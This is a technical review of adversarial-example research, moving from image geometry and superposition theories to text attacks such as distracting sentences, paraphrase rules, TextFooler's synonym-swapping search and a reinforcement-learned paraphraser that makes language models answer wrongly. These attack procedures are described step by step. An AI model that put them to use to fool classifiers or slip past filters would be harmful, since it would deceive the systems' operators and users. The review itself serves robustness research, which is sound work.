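"Adversarial Spheres" (Gilmer et al., 2018) describes a task in which the correct label is never in doubt. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to name the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million more. They then searched for errors by moving each point along the surface of its sphere, which can't change the correct label. On average, the nearest error they found was only 0.18 from a random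 point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit that applies to any classifier on this task. If it gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

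Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require cutting the error rate from one in 100 to roughly one in 600,000.

The squares of a point's coordinates must add up to 1 on the inner sphere, so with 500 coordinates, each is typically only about 0.045 in size. Nearly all the surface therefore lies close to the equator, whichever direction is chosen as north. For a given total area of errors, the average distance from points on the sphere to the nearest error is greatest when the errors form a single cap around a pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator, which is close to most of the points.

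If this is the explanation, the design of the network should matter little. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on training sets of different sizes, and all came close to the theoretical limit. On this task, a network can move its errors substantially further away only by making fewer of them. One design, whose units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary with unlimited data and then had no adversarial examples. With a million training points, its boundary was wrong in most of the 500 directions, although its estimated error rate was at most one in 100 billion.

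Photographs don't cover a sphere evenly, which limits what the theorem can explain. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST digits but was still at an L2 distance of 6.59 from a typical digit. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore allows far more robustness than the network had, and adversarial training has increased robustness without lowering the ordinary error rate. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) derives related limits for class boundaries of any shape and also considers images with pixel values between 0 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, concludes that this kind of geometry probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself, because real data may have much more structure than a uniform sphere.

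### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the network has learned something true about the data, which people happen not to notice. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so that it helps to predict the label
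- f is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even when an attacker chooses the worst allowed change to each image

A useful, non-robust feature correlates with the correct label, but a small change to the input can reverse that correlation. Standard training uses any feature that lowers the loss, so a classifier may rely on a faint texture of this kind as well as on visible features such as an animal's ears.

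To test whether such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set with labels that look wrong:

1. They took a training image, for example of a dog, and chose a new label, such as "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. People would still see a dog.
3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

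The new network learned a good deal about real cats. It should have learned nothing about them if the alterations were meaningless noise that happened to exploit one network's blind spots. The table shows accuracy on unaltered test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
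| Altered images, new label fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the stricter test. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network that learns what dogs look like will misclassify real dogs as cats. Learning the visible features therefore lowers the score in this version, but accuracy is still more than four times that of guessing.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, training a new network in the ordinary way on images meant to preserve only the features that an adversarially trained network responds to. The new network was accurate and fairly robust on the original test images, even though its training included no attacks. A network trained on a control set made with an ordinary network had good accuracy but almost no robustness. To study transfer, they compared five network designs. The designs that learned most from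 the mislabelled images were also the ones that the original network's adversarial examples fooled most often, as one would expect if both results depend on the same hidden features.

Several researchers replied in the journal *Distill* in 2019, and Ilyas and colleagues discuss the main objections. Gabriel Goh estimated how much visible information had leaked into the images with random labels, and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. This objection doesn't apply to the fixed-label version, where a leak would lower the accuracy. Goh also noted that a feature can meet the formal definition of "non-robust" by mixing a visible, useful pattern with a useless, fragile one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows this, but answer that a network trained on such mixtures would not have done well on the unaltered images.

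Preetum Nakkiran's reply narrows the theory further. He constructed adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks and that can't teach a new network anything about the real classes. At least some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, and Ilyas and colleagues agree that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of parameters. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) instead questions how useful non-robust features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone, which is a much broader test than predicting the labels of one dataset.

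The mislabelling experiment is still the most direct evidence from real images for any of these theories. It shows that adversarial changes can carry information about the classes, but it doesn't measure what share of adversarial examples arise this way.

### More features than dimensions

Another theory concerns how a network stores features. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions, which the paper calls superposition.

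Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. In one small model, five features shared two dimensions by pointing to the corners of a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours. When one feature is fully on, each neighbour appears to be on at about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees. This false signal, called interference, does little harm if features are rarely active at the same time, because the network can filter out weak signals.

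The model compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Without superposition, the first output depends on the inputs with weights (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, c, −c, c, …), where c is small. An attacker can leave the first input alone and slightly change all the others in the direction that shifts the first output most. The effects of these changes add up as in the linear argument above, but superposition gives a reason for the small unwanted weights.

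Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to a tenth of the average input size. The damage from these changes more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability. In models with 100 features and 20 dimensions, they made features rarer, which increases superposition. The models generally became easier to attack, though vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. To test the reverse effect, they trained the models on adversarial examples, and superposition fell. In the pair of models they compared most closely, the ordinary one had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

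Gorton and Lewis could vary only robustness in ResNet18, an image classifier, because there is no known way to adjust superposition in a full-sized network. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a network's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. The approximations were more accurate for robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition. A many-step attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, although the fast gradient sign method raised it only to 128. This evidence is weaker than the toy-model results, because adversarial training may make activations easier to approximate for some other reason.

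Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made a more exact prediction. In a small linear model with known directions for each class, they calculated which change to the input should work best and compared it with the changes that a gradient-based search found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.92 to 0.97. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. As predicted, attacks transferred more often when correlations in the training data forced separately trained models into nearly the same arrangement of features. The rate was 98%, compared with 5% when the data did not constrain the arrangement.

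Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which are image networks with an architecture similar to that of language models. They narrowed the layer before the final classification. With only two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, interference between the class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between the final class directions therefore can't be the whole cause, although features may also overlap in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

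The main evidence against a simple link comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and defined the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Fifty equally active features give F = 50, and features that are rarely active add little. If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower F for a network of a given size. In small image networks, it lowered F by up to 60% on ten-class problems but as much as doubled it on two-class problems. Wide networks gained features even with ten classes. But more features don't necessarily mean more harmful interference, since a network might arrange them more safely. Gorton and Lewis had also noticed that robust models resisted attacks better than their overall level of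 superposition would suggest.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tried to connect superposition with non-robust features. He gave a toy model 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, which stood in for non-robust features. Adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity he tried. The set-up made this result likely, because with 90% sparsity the attack could change an input by about 0.9 in total, and no weak feature ever exceeded 0.2, so the attack could easily overwhelm any of them. Whether real networks lose their non-robust features in this way is still unknown. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), similarly cautions that a formula for an attack on overlapping features doesn't by itself show that the overlap causes the vulnerability.

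### What carries over to text

The linearity argument applies only partly to language models. A question may have only 30 words, and a word cannot change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. An attacker can still use the gradient to estimate which replacements would shift the score most, so the argument remains relevant to deliberate attacks. It is less relevant to ordinary paraphrases, which are not chosen to exploit the model's weights. If their effects on the score mostly cancel, as random changes do in the example with 1,000 inputs, they should flip an answer mainly when the score was already near the decision threshold. But rewording a whole sentence is not a small change, so this prediction is uncertain.

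The sphere theorem doesn't apply to sentences, which are discrete and don't cover a smooth surface, but its lesson loosely carries over. A model that rarely fails can still fail on some paraphrases of a question. Suppose ten words in a question each have three acceptable synonyms. Counting the original words, the question has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible wordings. If the model failed on just one wording in 100,000, it would still fail on about ten of them.

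The theory of non-robust features carries over most easily to text, because its definition doesn't depend on pixels. If the allowed changes are paraphrases instead of small shifts in brightness, a feature is non-robust when it helps predict the answer in ordinary data but a rewording can remove or reverse it. Word cues and familiar sentence patterns are obvious candidates. Any reader can see them, unlike a faint texture in a photograph, and can tell that they have no bearing on the answer. This makes the theory easier to test on text, since a researcher can change a suspected cue without changing the meaning.

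Superposition almost certainly exists in language models. Stevinson and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has to distinguish more than 128,000 tokens using 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. Bereska and colleagues measured many times more effective features than neurons in an early layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. But both groups, like Gorton and Lewis, ran their robustness experiments on image networks and toy models. Interference can make a language model sensitive to paraphrase only if some natural wording activates the harmful combination of features, and none of these experiments tested whether ordinary rewordings do.

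## Attacks that search for a rewording the model gets wrong

Words can't be changed by small amounts, so most attacks on text work by trial and error instead of following a gradient. A program proposes altered versions of a text, discards those that seem to change its meaning, and runs the model on the rest. It stops if the model makes a mistake, and otherwise continues from the version that came closest to causing one. The program needs the model's answers, and preferably its probabilities, but not its parameters. The difficult part is discarding the right versions, because changing a text's meaning is an easy way to change the model's answer.

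### Distracting sentences in reading passages

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this difficulty by leaving the existing text alone and adding a sentence to it. They considered paraphrasing, but thought that programs couldn't do it reliably enough because most edits to a sentence change what it means. Their test material was SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which every answer is a phrase from the paragraph. One question asks which city the inventor Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the answer is Prague. The attack has four steps:

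1. Change key words in the question, so that "Tesla" becomes "Tadakatsu" and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. Choose a false answer of the right kind, such as Chicago.
3. Combine the two into a statement with hand-written rules: "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."
4. Have people correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the right answer. Then try up to five approved sentences at the end of the paragraph, and keep the one that leads to the model's worst answer.

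Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which measures from 0 to 100 how well the words of an answer match those of the correct one. The average over sixteen published models fell from 75.4 to 36.4. With one approved sentence picked at random, the average was about 47, so most of the drop occurred without any search. People's scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with a randomly picked sentence. In a harsher version, a program assembled ten words, grammatical or not, by replacing one word at a time with whichever candidate lowered the model's expected score most. The average over four models fell from 75.7 to 6.7.

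These models treated sentences with different meanings as equivalent, which Jia and Liang call overstability. A paraphrase test looks for the opposite mistake, oversensitivity, in which a model treats equivalent sentences as different. Both mistakes could come from matching words instead of meanings. In 96.6% of the failures, the model took its answer from the added sentence. Models also resisted the attack better when the question repeated a phrase from the paragraph. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still answered correctly shared four consecutive words with the paragraph, compared with 21.0% of those the attack made it get wrong.

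### Rewriting rules and rearranged sentences

A year later, two groups used machine translation to generate paraphrases, which Jia and Liang had considered too difficult. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) translated sentences into Portuguese and French and back, and looked for versions that changed a model's answer from correct to wrong. They then extracted simple replacement rules that caused the same failure on many inputs. The table gives some of these rules for models that answer questions about a text or a picture, or that label film reviews as positive or negative.

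| Task | Rule | Example of a changed answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions | "?" becomes "??" | Length of the Rhine: "1,230 km" to "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| Picture questions | "What" becomes "Which" before a noun | Colour of a jet: "Gray" to "White" | 3.9% |
| Picture questions | "color" becomes "colour" | Colour of a tray: "Pink" to "Green" | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | "is" becomes "was" | "Ray Charles was legendary": positive to negative | 4% |
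| Film reviews | "movie" becomes "film" | "the film pretty much sucked": negative to positive | 2% |

Most of these edits are too small for a change of meaning to explain the errors. The picture model probably failed on questions beginning with "Which" because it had seen none in training. The last column counts only answers that went from right to wrong. The picture model's ordinary error rate was 44.4%, so the same rules may also have corrected some of its wrong answers, and the net loss could be smaller.

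Some of the losses may not be real errors either. When "What is" became "What's" in a question about another name for the fish oncorhynchus, the answer changed from "chum salmon" to "keta". The scientific name of the chum salmon is *Oncorhynchus keta*, so both answers arguably refer to the same fish.

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared their program with people, who had ten attempts at rewording each input and could see immediately whether the model's answer had changed. Other people then judged whether the rewordings kept the original meaning. For questions about pictures, the program found a rewording that kept the meaning but changed the model's answer in 36% of cases, and people did so in 34%. When people chose the best of the program's top five suggestions, the rate rose to 45%. The program was good at finding rewordings that broke the model, but people were better at recognising which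 ones still asked the same question.

In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) changed the structure of the sentence instead of single words. They used millions of sentence pairs, produced by translating Czech text into English, to train a network that rewords a sentence to follow a given grammatical outline. The network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure", and a classifier that had correctly labelled the first version as negative labelled the second as positive.

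They paraphrased each sentence using ten randomly chosen outlines, discarded paraphrases too different from the original, and counted the sentence as broken if the classifier misclassified any of the rest. On film reviews, 41.8% of sentences broke, compared with 20.2% for ten ordinary back-translations. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 33.8% and 20.4%. The test did not search beyond these ten attempts, so it is closer to random sampling than most attacks are.

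Iyyer and colleagues showed people 100 of the successful film-review paraphrases, and the people's labels matched the original label 77.1% of the time. Up to about a quarter of the successful paraphrases may therefore have changed the right answer or made it unclear. Some mismatches could instead be human error, since people sometimes disagree with the official labels of unaltered reviews.

### TextFooler

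*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) presents TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with synonyms and uses the model's probabilities to decide which words to replace. BERT is a language model from Google that developers commonly adapted for classification at the time. Jin and colleagues also attacked an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. One of the sentences they altered to attack it was a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

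The attack begins by measuring how much each word matters. It deletes the word, runs the classifier again and records how far the probability of the correct label falls:

importance of w = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text without w)

Suppose the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence and 0.60 without "contrived". The importance of "contrived" is then 0.30. If deleting a word changes the label, the word's importance also includes the increase in the new label's probability. The attack ranks the words by importance and ignores very common ones such as "the" and "when".

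It then works down the list. For each word, it does the following:

1. Collect up to 50 near-synonyms. Each word in the vocabulary has a list of numbers, a word vector, designed so that synonyms point in similar directions. Candidates must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word.
2. Remove candidates that are a different part of speech, such as a noun in place of a verb.
3. Put each remaining candidate into the sentence, and compare the new sentence with the old one using a separate network that turns whole sentences into vectors. Discard the candidate if the similarity is too low.
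4. Run the classifier on what is left. If any candidate changes the label, choose the one whose sentence is most similar to the original, and stop. Otherwise keep the candidate that lowers the probability of the correct label most, and go on to the next word.

Suppose that replacing "contrived" with "engineered" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.90 to 0.75. That isn't enough to change the label, so the attack keeps the replacement and tries another word. The version that finally fooled the LSTM also replaced "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully": "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." Readers would still take this as a complaint. But "contrived" is itself a criticism, while "engineered" is nearly neutral, so the rewording also removed some real evidence that the review was negative.

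The table shows how TextFooler's attacks affected BERT on 1,000 test examples from each dataset. In the last row, the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Film reviews, full length | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
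| Business reviews (Yelp) | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |

Most of the attack's effect came from ranking the words to decide which to replace. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but picked them at random, BERT got 68.3% of the one-sentence film reviews right, compared with 11.5% when they used the ranking. The random version still chose the most damaging synonym for each word, so random synonyms would presumably have lowered accuracy less.

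Texts altered to fool one model often didn't fool others. BERT correctly labelled 90.2% of the full-length film reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool a convolutional network, almost the same as its accuracy on unaltered reviews. The attacks transferred better on the sentence pairs, where models got between 32% and 51% of each other's adversarial examples wrong. Those texts average only eight words, so changing one word has a larger effect on the meaning.

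### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

Jin and colleagues had two people judge 100 altered texts from each of two tasks. The judges gave altered film reviews the same label as the originals 92% of the time, and the average similarity score was 0.91, where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. But the researchers also listed mistakes, such as "shows the ransom money" becoming "testify the ransom money". They warned that a synonym can change the right answer in tasks with sentence pairs. For example, "a kid is running" follows from a sentence about a kid with a red hat, but "a girl is running" doesn't.

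Morris and colleagues asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, instead of whether the two texts were similar, and got much lower ratings. TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 on their scale from 1 to 5, below the 4 they require. An older attack that alters texts with a genetic algorithm averaged 2.70. In one of TextFooler's successes, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" had become "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The model labelled the new version negative, which is arguably correct. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

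They then kept TextFooler's search but tightened its filters. They raised the minimum similarity for words to 0.9, from 0.5 in the version they tested, and the minimum for sentences to 0.98. They chose these values so that people would on average agree that the meaning was the same. They also rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack on BERT succeeded, and people's average rating of whether the meaning stayed the same.

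| Dataset | Success, original filters | Success, stricter filters | Rating, original filters | Rating, stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

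A success rate of 5% to 15% is far lower than the original results suggested. The limit on word similarity made the largest difference. Removing it raised the success rate on Yelp from 5.3% to 74.6%, while removing only the grammar check raised it to 5.8%. A more thorough search didn't help much. With the same strict filters on one-sentence film reviews, the genetic algorithm ran the model about 4,400 times per text and succeeded 12.0% of the time, compared with 10.6% for a search that ran it 27 times.

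Other studies also found that most automatic attacks fail human checks. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to rate from 1 to 7 whether single word replacements preserved the meaning. In context, only 24% of TextFooler's replacements scored above 5, where 5 means "somewhat agree". An attack with several replacements is valid only if all of them are. If each has an independent 24% chance, two replacements are both valid about 6% of the time, and three only 1.4%. Averaging over the number of words that the attacks changed, Hauser and colleagues estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve the meaning, with a range of 1% to 4% across the four attacks they studied. The calculation is rough because replacements in the same sentence aren't independent. They also point out that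 filters as strict as those of Morris and colleagues reject some replacements that people accept, so the true success rate of valid synonym attacks may be higher than 5% to 15%.

*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), a test collection built from several kinds of attack, required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label. In three of its tasks, its checks removed an average of 86% to 96% of the generated examples. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), an entry in a competition on fooling text classifiers, did well on automatic measures of meaning, but people judged that only 11% of its adversarial examples preserved the meaning. In one example, the attack changed "a professional athlete" to "a professional maid".

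A change of meaning doesn't always change the correct label, however. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, 378 people labelled the output of nine attacks on review classifiers. They gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the unaltered ones. For TextFooler, the figure was 85.9%, which is not reliably different from the figure for unaltered texts. For two other attacks it was 55.4%, close to guessing. Most of TextFooler's reviews are therefore adversarial examples, since the correct label is unchanged and the model gets it wrong. But most of them are not paraphrases, so the high success rates aren't evidence that models fail on faithful rewordings.

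### A paraphraser trained to cause errors

Besides swapping synonyms, an attack can use a language model to rewrite a whole question. *Hallucination-R1* trains a model to write paraphrases that make another model give wrong answers. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like the high-scoring ones. The search takes place mainly during training. Afterward, the paraphraser can reword new questions without testing each version on the target model.

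The paraphraser starts as Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its training questions come from SimpleQuestions, a set of short factual questions, and include about 7,000 that another copy of Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly. The score for a paraphrase has three parts:

- equivalence: 1 if a larger model, DeepSeek-V3, judges that the paraphrase asks the same question, and 0 if not
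- diversity: from 0 to 1, depending on how much the paraphrase differs from others of the same question
- error: 2 if the answer to the paraphrase is wrong, 1 if it only loosely matches the correct answer, and 0 if it is right

In the first stage of training, the score is equivalence plus diversity. A paraphrase that fails the equivalence check scores zero in either stage. The second stage adds the error score, but a paraphrase that the model answers correctly scores zero. In this stage, an accepted paraphrase with a diversity of 0.5 scores 3.5 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The first stage is necessary because an untrained paraphraser would fail the equivalence check so often that it would seldom receive useful feedback.

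The researchers tested each target model only on questions it had answered correctly in the original wording, which introduces its own bias. They counted a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 accepted the paraphrase and the target model answered it incorrectly. The table gives their results for SimpleQuestions. The last column gives the failure rate over five paraphrases, calculated from the one-paraphrase rate by assuming that failures are independent.

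| Target model | Fails on one paraphrase | Fails on at least one of five | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.9% | 26.0% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 34.6% | 71.2% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.8% | 71.1% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.1% | 50.3% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.8% | 51.4% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1% | 86.7% | 92% |

GPT-5 has a 9.9% chance of failing on one paraphrase. If the failures were independent, it would fail on at least one of five paraphrases for about 41% of questions (1 − 0.901⁵). The actual figure is 26%, so the failures cluster on certain questions. If all five paraphrases are about equally hard, a question with at least one failure has 1.9 failures on average, compared with 1.2 under independence. The clustering is even stronger for the two DeepSeek models.

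Clusters would form if a model had learned some answers only weakly, so that rewording the question easily led it to a wrong one, and had learned others well. They could also form because of flaws in the test. Some questions may have more than one acceptable answer but only one in the answer key, so a model loses the point whenever it gives another. Some may also be hard to reword without changing their meaning, and several of their paraphrases could share the same fault.

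As in the synonym attacks, the equivalence check is a weak point, and here the paraphraser was trained to pass it. The researchers had people judge 500 paraphrases of questions from another dataset, TruthfulQA. The people accepted 83%, while DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% over the whole dataset. These similar rates don't show that the two accepted the same paraphrases. If 5% of the accepted paraphrases asked something different, and nearly all the answers to these counted as wrong, they would account for about half of GPT-5's failures on a single paraphrase. They would account for a much smaller share of failures in models that fail a third of the time.

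Training the paraphraser also has a limited benefit, most of which seems to come from getting more paraphrases through the equivalence check rather than from making those paraphrases more harmful. With Qwen2.5-7B as the target on TruthfulQA, the paraphraser caused a failure on 30.3% of questions with one attempt before training and 45.5% after. The share of its paraphrases that passed the check rose from 64.7% to 87.5%. Dividing the failure rates by these shares gives a failure rate among accepted paraphrases of roughly 47% before training and 52% after. DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training for the task, caused failures on 50.8% of questions with one attempt and 84.5% with five, compared with 45.5% and 85.8% for the trained paraphraser.

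The researchers instructed every paraphraser, including DeepSeek-V3, to expose the target's weaknesses, and suggested techniques such as double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The failure rates therefore apply to deliberately awkward questions, and people who type a question normally would probably see fewer failures. GPT-5 did far better than the smaller models on the same kind of questions, and it is no longer OpenAI's strongest model.

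### The worst of eleven wordings

A simpler way to find a bad wording is to write several and keep the one with the lowest score. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) did this with requests like those people send to chatbots. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request, and people checked and corrected all of them, so their meaning is less likely to have changed than in most automatic attacks. Another version of GPT-4 then compared each tested model's response with its own response. The score is the estimated probability that the tested model's response is better, so 50% would mean the two models are equally good.

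Llama-2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, averaged 29.2% over the eleven wordings. Its score was 9.4% on the worst wording of each request and 54.9% on the best. The other six models had similar gaps between worst and best. Larger models in the same family had higher average scores, but their scores did not vary less between wordings.

The worst score depends heavily on how many wordings are tried. For Llama-2-70B-chat, it was 21.0% with two wordings, 14.0% with five and 9.4% with eleven, and it was still falling. Across wordings of the same request, scores had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. With eleven independent draws from a normal distribution with that spread, the highest and lowest would differ by about 50 points. The 45-point gap that Cao and colleagues report is therefore about what ordinary variation between wordings would produce, even if none of the wordings were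 exceptionally bad.

The worst wording for one model was seldom the worst for another. Among the three Llama models, all agreed on it for only about 2% of requests, and across all seven models almost never. Cao and colleagues also compared the complete rankings of the eleven wordings with Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that is 1 if all the rankings are identical. They describe a value of 0.443 for the Llama models as moderate agreement. But k models that ranked the wordings at random would have an average W of 1/k, or 0.33 for three models. The average correlation between two rankings is

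(kW − 1) / (k − 1)

which gives only about 0.16 for the Llama models, and 0.11 for all seven.

The models also could not reliably identify which wording would produce the better response. When Cao and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-chat the best and worst wordings of a request, it chose the best one 58.9% of the time. ChatGPT did so 51.0% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A small network trained to predict the better wording from Llama-2-7B's internal activations was also close to chance. Each model may have its own weak wordings, but the results would look much the same if many of the differences came from chance variation in the responses or in GPT-4's verdicts. Scoring the same wording several times would help to separate these two explanations.

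## Questions reworded by people

Some researchers have people write the new versions of questions, check them, or ask questions in their own words, rather than searching for a wording that defeats a model. In several of these studies, other things changed along with the wording.

### Paraphrased reading questions

Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, reworded questions from SQuAD, the reading test to which Jia and Liang had added distracting sentences, and left the passages unchanged. A neural network wrote the paraphrases, in one case replacing "incompatible with what" with "inconsistent with what". Two people rated each of 3,000 paraphrases, and Gan and Ng accepted only those that both thought had the same meaning as the original. They kept at most one paraphrase per original, which left 1,062 questions. They didn't run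 any question-answering model while making this set, so no paraphrase was chosen because it made a model fail.

They wrote a second set of 56 questions by hand to mislead the models. One passage mentions that *Doctor Who* has "been televised since 1963" and, further on, that it was filmed for HDTV from 2009. The original question asks in what year the programme began "being shown in HDTV". The new version asks since what year it has "been televised in HDTV", which means the same but uses "televised", the word that appears next to the wrong date in the passage. The answer changed from 2009 to 1963.

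The table gives F1 scores for three models. DrQA and BiDAF are older reading systems than BERT.

| Model | Ordinary set, original | Reworded | Reworded, after retraining | Misleading set, original | Reworded | Reworded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.8 | 87.6 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 63.2 | 73.9 |
| DrQA | 76.3 | 74.3 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 48.9 | 49.9 |
| BiDAF | 76.9 | 73.5 | 75.9 | 81.6 | 38.3 | 47.5 |

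Ordinary rewording lowered the models' scores by two to three points, and misleading rewording lowered them by 26 to 43. BERT's exactly correct answers fell from 888 to 848 out of 1,062 in the ordinary set, and from 46 to 32 out of 56 in the misleading one. These are net losses, so more answers may have changed between right and wrong. Some of the small loss on the ordinary set may come from clumsy English, because the paraphrases had to keep the meaning but didn't have to be fluent. The large loss on the misleading set is further evidence of the word matching that Jia and Liang had found, but it doesn't apply to questions in general, because Gan and Ng chose passages that contained a tempting wrong answer.

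They retrained the models separately for each test set, each time adding 25,000 machine-made paraphrases to the training data without human checks. For the misleading set, they built the paraphrases from phrases in the passage. BERT then got 7 more of the 56 misleading questions exactly right, BiDAF 5 more and DrQA 1 more. On the ordinary set, BERT gained 11 questions out of 1,062, which could be just the usual variation between training runs. Scores on the unaltered SQuAD questions fell by at most 1.3 points.

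In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering*, Shah, Chen and colleagues collected far more rewordings, all written by people, with three for each of 40,000 questions about pictures. They too found leading models brittle to rewording.

### Several ways to state one fact

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tests models on facts they must have learned in training, unlike SQuAD, which supplies the answer in a passage. Its collection, ParaRel, has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. For example, "Homeland originally aired on" and "Homeland premiered on" should both be completed with the same television network. Experts gathered patterns from earlier collections and Wikipedia, added some of their own, and discarded any they couldn't agree on. Students checked a sample and accepted 95.5% of the pairs as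 paraphrases, and the researchers then fixed further problems.

BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, had to choose the missing word from a list of possible answers. Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings for which a model gives the same answer, right or wrong. A few odd wordings can make consistency low. Eight wordings form 28 pairs, and if a model gives one answer for six wordings and another for the other two, only 16 of the pairs agree, or 57%.

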